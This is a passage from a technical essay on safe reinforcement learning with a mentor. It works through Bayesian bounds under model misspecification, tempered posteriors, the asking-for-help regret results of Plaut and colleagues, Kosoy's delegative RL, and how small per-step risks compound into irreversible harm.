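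Cohen and Hutter bound the weight of the true model with Doob's inequality, and most of their argument survives when the truth is outside the class. The ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) starts at 1 and never rises on average, whether or not μ is one of the hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore stays below 1/δ forever. The posterior weight of the nearest model is

wν(x)/ξ(x) = w × (ν(x)/μ(x)) × (μ(x)/ξ(x)).

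The last factor is at least δ. By the definition of η, the middle factor is at least (1 + η)^(−t) after t steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the nearest model's weight is thus at least

wδ(1 + η)^(−t)

at every step t. A model with a weight of at least 1 − β must be in the top-β set, because the models outside the set have a combined weight below 1 − β. The nearest model is therefore certain to stay, apart from the failure probability δ, only until the bound falls below 1 − β. For w = δ = 0.01, this takes roughly the following number of steps:

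| η | β = 1 − 10⁻⁶ | β = 1 − 10⁻⁹ | β = 1 − 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 1,160 | 1,850 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 11,500 | 18,400 |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 115,000 | 184,000 |

The guarantee lasts ten times as long if the model is ten times as accurate, but making 1 − β a thousand times smaller adds only 6,900 steps when η is 0.001. This still improves on the general argument that adds εT to the failure probability. For the same η, that argument may give no guarantee after 1,000 steps.

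The bound assumes that every outcome counts against the nearest model as much as η allows, so the model often keeps its weight for much longer than the bound guarantees. For a coin with probability 0.51 and a model with probability 0.50, η is 0.02 and the bound covers only 232 tosses. But the model's log-likelihood falls behind the truth's by only 0.0002 per toss on average, so losing the same factor of 100 takes about 23,000 tosses. If the only alternative is a model with probability 0.90, the posterior weight of the 0.50 model goes to 1.

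### Widening the set

Designers could keep the nearest model in the set for the whole run by shrinking 1 − β as fast as the bound shrinks. If w = δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, then 1 − β would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000 steps and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸ after 100,000.

The agent would then never discard a model whose log-loss exceeds the best model's by less than about η per step, even if the model is moderately wrong. A model of a fair coin that is off by d has about 2d² more log-loss per toss than the true model, so with η = 0.001 the agent permanently keeps models that are off by up to 0.022. The nearest model can be off by only 0.0005, so the set of kept models is about 45 times as wide as the error it has to cover.

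A wider set of models makes the agent more cautious and can also make it ask more. Suppose the worst model in the set always keeps the pessimistic value 0.02 below the estimated value of the mentor's policy. If the agent draws its random threshold Z uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks with probability 1% at every step, or 10,000 times per million steps on average, indefinitely.

### Tempering the posterior

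Another repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. A *tempered* posterior does this by raising each model's likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior weight. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) consider the probability of each hypothesis given only that the model's data resemble the observed data. One version of the resulting posterior is approximately tempered.

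Choosing λ is harder. Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, which tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest log-loss when a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior predicts each new observation. This penalizes a posterior whose hypotheses predict poorly on their own, even if their average predicts well. In the curve-fitting example, SafeBayes chose λ ≈ 0.4 and predicted far better than the ordinary posterior. It wouldn't help with the two coins, because both models have the same expected log-loss and a random draw therefore does equally well on average for every λ.

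*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several other ways to set λ. Many aim to match the posterior's spread to how much estimates would vary between repeated samples, but a single λ generally can't do this for every parameter at once. An agent with one long history also has no repeated samples to compare.

A fixed λ only delays false certainty. With λ = 0.1, one model reaches 95% of the posterior only after a surplus of 147, which takes about 21,600 tosses on average instead of 225. The swings stop only if λ falls as the data accumulate.

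If the agent uses λ = 1 for the first N steps and λ = N/t after that, the evidence never counts for more than N steps' worth. With N = 1,000, the two coins typically have weights of about 55% and 45% after a million tosses. The surplus becomes negligible relative to the number of tosses, so the weights converge to 50% each, reflecting that the data favour neither model.

This cap also removes the time limit on the earlier guarantee. For λ ≤ 1, the tempered likelihoods, weighted by the prior, add up to at most ξ(x)^λ. The nearest model's tempered weight is therefore at least w(ν(x)/ξ(x))^λ. Combining this with the bounds on the two likelihood ratios shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight is never below

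wδ(1 + η)^(−N).

For w = δ = 0.01, η = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.00004. With β = 1 − 10⁻⁶, the nearest model then stays in the set for the entire run with probability at least 99%.

As with the wider set, the drawback is that the agent stays uncertain forever. With these numbers, coin models that are off by as much as 0.08 may never leave the set. Wrong models keep some weight even if the truth is in the class, so the merging lemma no longer applies, and the proofs of mentor-level value and vanishing queries fail.

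Tempering also doesn't help a model that gives probability zero to something that happens, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Jewson describes methods that replace log-loss with a loss less sensitive to surprising outcomes. A single surprise then need not eliminate a model, but designers have to calibrate the scale of the new loss before they can interpret the posterior's spread.

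### Actions nobody has taken

The data can test a model only on the actions that someone takes. Suppose a sensor on the delivery agent's usual road gives a positive reading with probability 0.51, and the old bridge would collapse if the agent drove over it. The agent has two models, with equal prior weight:

| | Positive reading | Old bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.51 | Will collapse |
| Model A | 0.50 | Will collapse |
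| Model B | 0.51 | Is sound |

Model A is within 0.01 of the truth for every action. Model B is exactly right about the usual road but completely wrong about the bridge. The mentor always avoids the bridge, and so does the agent as long as model A is in its set of models.

Each reading shifts the log odds towards model B by 0.0002 on average. After about 69,000 readings, model A's weight falls below one in a million, and an agent with β = 1 − 10⁻⁶ drives onto the bridge without asking. With β = 1 − 10⁻¹², it does so after about 138,000 readings. The log-loss bound holds throughout, and the mixture's predictions about the usual road improve as model A loses weight.

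Capping the evidence at 1,000 steps would prevent this accident. The log odds in favour of model B would settle at about 0.2, so model A would keep about 45% of the posterior and the agent would stay off the bridge. This works only because the class contains a model that is right about the bridge. If every model were wrong about it, no reweighting based on readings from the usual road would help.

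Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses modified twins that give zero reward once an event E has happened. These twins offer some protection even when every model is slightly wrong, and a slightly stronger condition than the proof needs makes this protection independent of the truth. Suppose the prior is over programs, and each program has its own twin with at least c times the program's prior weight. Until E happens, no data can change the ratio of a program's weight to its twin's, so the twins together hold at least a fraction c of the posterior.

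If β is at least 1 − c, the models outside the top-β set have a combined weight below c. The set must therefore contain at least one twin, which is enough to keep the agent from causing E by itself. This holds however long the run is, even if no model is close to the truth. For the earlier example of a 20-bit event, a β of about 0.999999 is enough.

The protection ends once E has happened. If the mentor drives over the bridge on a dry day and the bridge holds, the event "someone crosses the bridge" has a precedent, and its twins are either refuted or no longer relevant. The protection then covers a crossing after heavy rain only if the event "someone crosses the bridge after heavy rain" has twins of its own with enough prior weight.

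## Whether a small error per step is tolerable when harm is irreversible

An error floor of 0.0001 per step hardly matters if each error only reduces reward slightly. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses about 1 point in 10,000 steps. But if 0.0001 is the chance that a step ends in an irreversible disaster, the agent gets through 10,000 steps with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of getting through 100,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

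Even a very accurate model can leave such a floor on the risk per step. A KWIK learner with a finite class and no noise predicts each action's risk to within 2D, so the action that looks safest may be up to 4D riskier than the safest one. If D is 0.000025, that extra risk can be as high as 0.0001 at every step.

### The product of payoffs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a learning problem around this difficulty. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries a mentor, who then shows the action she would take. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees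 only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 37% chance of survival, the regret is 0.63. Since regret can't exceed 1, an upper bound that stays constant as T grows may guarantee very little. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the expected regret and the share of rounds with a query to go to zero as the planned length of the run increases.

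This is much stricter than the usual goal in online learning, which only requires the average regret per round to approach zero. A total regret of √T meets that goal. For T = 10,000, the total is 100, or 0.01 per round. If each round carried a 0.01 risk of irreversible harm, the chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

To see what the stricter goal requires, let the mentor be perfectly safe and let qₜ be the agent's risk in round t. The agent's chance of survival is the product of the terms 1 − qₜ, which satisfies

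1 − Σqₜ ≤ Π(1 − qₜ) ≤ exp(−Σqₜ).

Regret goes to zero exactly when the sum of the risks does. This requires the average risk over T rounds to shrink faster than 1/T, which is impossible if the risk in every round stays above a fixed positive level.

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, because regret compares the agent with her. If she has a 0.0001 risk of disaster per round and the agent has twice that, the regret is about 0.23 after 10,000 rounds. After 100,000 rounds it is almost zero, but only because both would almost certainly have caused a disaster by then. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

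### Why access to a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor may follow any policy, every algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than the number of time steps T has a worst-case expected regret that goes to 1 as T grows. In the worst case, the agent is then nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

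The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change freely from one section to the next, and a query in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 100 queries and 10,000 sections, and the risk rises by 1 per unit of distance from the nearest edge of a section. The wrong action then has an average risk of 0.000025. At least 9,900 sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong in about 495,000 rounds. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of survival is about 4 in a million. The agent could query every section if there were far fewer of them, and wrong actions would be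 nearly harmless if there were far more.

The theorem limits how much enlarging the class can help. The class of all policies contains the mentor's, but no agent can learn that class both safely and with few queries. Cohen and Hutter's Probably Respecting Precedent theorem is consistent with this because it doesn't bound the number of queries.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The positive theorem adds two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. (A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in small regions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.)

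The second assumption, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For situations x and x′, taking her action for x′ in situation x is at most L‖x − x′‖ riskier than taking her action for x, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations.

With two possible actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and give each the same weight.
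2. In each round, query the mentor with probability p, and reduce the weight of every policy that gave the wrong action.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random according to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
4. Look for a stored situation within distance r in which the mentor took that same action. If there is one, take the action. Otherwise, ask the mentor, do what she does, and store the situation with her answer.

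The first three steps are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, with random checks instead of constant feedback. The fourth step adds protection against catastrophe. The agent doesn't need to know L or the payoffs, so the same run satisfies the guarantee for every kind of catastrophe to which local generalization applies.

The regret is at most the expected number of wrong proposals times the most that one of them can cost, which is Lr. Plaut and colleagues choose r and p so that this product goes to zero while queries become rarer. For situations described by n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds give:

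| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

If a situation is described by ten numbers, the run must be about 4 trillion times as long to halve the share of rounds in which the agent makes a query. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but for most realistic descriptions of a situation, the theorem allows it to ask almost all the time.

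### What each assumption contributes

Both papers by this group assume that the mentor's policy is in the class. The follow-up, described below, notes that typical bounds without realizability would be too weak for its final result, and lists knowledge of the class as an assumption future work could relax. The 2024 proof is modular enough to show what happens when the mentor's policy is outside the class, and the derivation here uses the Littlestone version.

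The number of wrong proposals depends on the class because Hedge's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy in the class. If the mentor's policy is in the class, the best policy makes no errors. If the mentor departs from the best policy in ℓ rounds, the expected number of wrong proposals and the bound on queries each rise by at most ℓ.

The risk from a wrong proposal doesn't depend on the hypothesis class. The agent takes a proposed action only if the mentor took the same action in a situation within distance r, whichever policy proposed it. By local generalization, the action is then at most Lr riskier than the mentor's choice.

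Suppose that L is 1 and r is 0.0001, and that over a million rounds the agent makes 100 wrong proposals when the mentor is in the class. The bound on the total added risk is then:

| Case | Wrong proposals | Most that each can cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| No class: the agent copies the nearest stored answer | Up to 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| No local generalization | 100 | 1 | 100 |
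| The mentor departs from the class in 1,000 rounds | 1,100 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| Local generalization is off by up to 0.001 | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.11 |
| Both of these errors at once | 1,100 | 0.0011 | 1.21 |

The agent needs both local generalization and a correct hypothesis class, but each assumption can be slightly wrong. If an error of 0.001 in local generalization counted in all million rounds, it would add 1,000 to the bound on the probability of irreversible harm, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Because the hypothesis class is right, the error counts in only 100 rounds and adds 0.1.

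These margins don't last as T grows. For the guarantee to hold, ℓ must grow more slowly than 1/r, which is T^(2/(2n+1)) under Plaut and colleagues' settings. Over a million rounds, 1/r is 10,000 exceptions if one number describes a situation (n = 1), but only about 4 if ten numbers are needed (n = 10). A recurring exception counts each time it occurs.

If the mentor departs from the class in a fixed share of rounds, the bound eventually fails. A smaller r can't prevent this, because r would have to shrink faster than 1/T to offset the errors, and storing situations that close together could take more than T queries even along a single line.

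Designers who rely on familiarity also need a suitable measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues discuss an X-ray example in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot reaches 3 millimetres. A measure based on size alone would treat a 3.1-millimetre spot as familiar after a query about a 3-millimetre one. They reply that a better description of the spots would put the two far apart, and that the agent only has to measure the distance to the nearest relevant query. Their theorem assumes that the agent measures this distance perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem.

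### Actions with lasting effects

In the 2024 model, an adversary chooses the inputs, and regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence. An agent that enters a bad but survivable state is therefore judged only on what it does there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. The agent acts without resets in a Markov decision process with possibly infinitely many states, some of which it can never leave. Regret is the difference in total reward between the agent's run and a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state.

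They reach their theorem through three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

1. Start with an online learner that sees every correct answer, and show it only a random sample. If it makes at most 9 mistakes with full feedback, it makes at most 90 on average when it sees a tenth of the answers.
2. Add the familiarity test. The total added risk is then at most Lr times the number of mistakes.
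3. Use the same algorithm in the Markov decision process. The regret there is at most T + 1 times the bound from the second step, if local generalization holds for both transitions and rewards.

The third reduction resembles the side-by-side argument that extends a guarantee to a nearby environment. Each wrong action in a familiar state shifts the distribution of the next state by at most Lr in total variation distance, and the sum of these shifts bounds the probability that the agent's run ever separates from the mentor's. A 1% probability of separation lowers the agent's expected reward by at most 1% of the highest possible reward. Errors before separation can also reduce its immediate reward.

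Both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their averages per step go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states with irreversible transitions. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent currently learns only from queries, so an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number it needs.

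### Delegating with a finite set of models

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already proved a regret bound for environments with traps. Her agent considers N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each combines a Markov decision process with a policy for an advisor, who fills the mentor's role. In every hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability in each state.

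The agent periodically draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the policy that is optimal under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, it acts. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what she does. It permanently discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

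This agent can do better than its advisor. If she makes the best choice only one time in ten, the agent can still learn to make it every time. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches the mentor's performance. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, Kosoy's bound on average regret shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that looks 10,000 times as far ahead has a regret bound one tenth as large but needs ten times as many delegations.

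The regret bound is informative only for very long horizons. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, the advisor chooses optimally at least one time in ten, and a recoverable error loses about ten steps' worth of reward. If we ignore an unspecified constant, the bound falls below its trivial value of 1 only when the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds about 350 million steps.

Kosoy's safety check depends on realizability. If the true hypothesis is still under consideration, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe. If no hypothesis is true, a single observation can remove this protection. Suppose the states record a delivery agent's location but not the weather, and the advisor crosses an old bridge only on dry days. Her first crossing rules out every hypothesis in which she never crosses. Under every remaining hypothesis, the bridge is safe,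 so the agent may drive over it in heavy rain without delegating.

The familiarity test would prevent this accident if its measure of distance included the weather, because a wet day would be far from the dry days when the mentor crossed. If the agent can't observe the weather, wet and dry days look identical to it, and local generalization fails.

### When a floor need not be fatal

An error floor is compatible with safety if the errors concern only recoverable outcomes. Suppose the mentor alternates between two safe roads for reasons that no hypothesis captures. The agent could choose a different road from hers every day without adding any risk of catastrophe. When the derivation above is applied to survival, these rounds don't need to count towards ℓ. The floor then affects only the reward, and its effect on the average is limited.

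For this to work, the hypotheses must be right about which outcomes are recoverable, even if they are wrong about much else. An agent could also learn only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes such an agent, which has no mentor but may abstain from acting. It roughly limits its learning to inputs that aren't too unfamiliar. Its average regret goes to zero when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from familiar ones, no agent can achieve this, because there is no safe way to explore. The approach also requires abstaining to be safe, which it isn't for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

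An error floor in the predictions is also harmless if the gap in risk between dangerous and safe actions is large enough, because the agent can then choose the safest action every time. The impossibility proof depends on there being many actions that are each only slightly riskier than the alternative. A bridge that will certainly collapse is therefore easier for an agent with a small error floor to avoid than a long series of slightly unsafe shortcuts, provided its prediction error for the bridge is also that small.

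Finally, the risk may fall as the agent learns. Whether it falls fast enough depends on whether the risks add up to a finite total:

| Added risk at step t | Survival after 10,000 steps | Survival after 1,000,000 steps | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 37% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/√t | 14% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 91% | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Statistical errors typically shrink like 1/√t, which is too slow if the risk at each step is proportional to the error. A risk of 0.01/t at step t would be acceptable for many purposes, because the probability of survival would decline very slowly. To reduce the risk from misspecification, though, the designers would have to bring the class closer to the truth during the run, for example by adding features, and the agent would need to ask more questions to learn about each addition.
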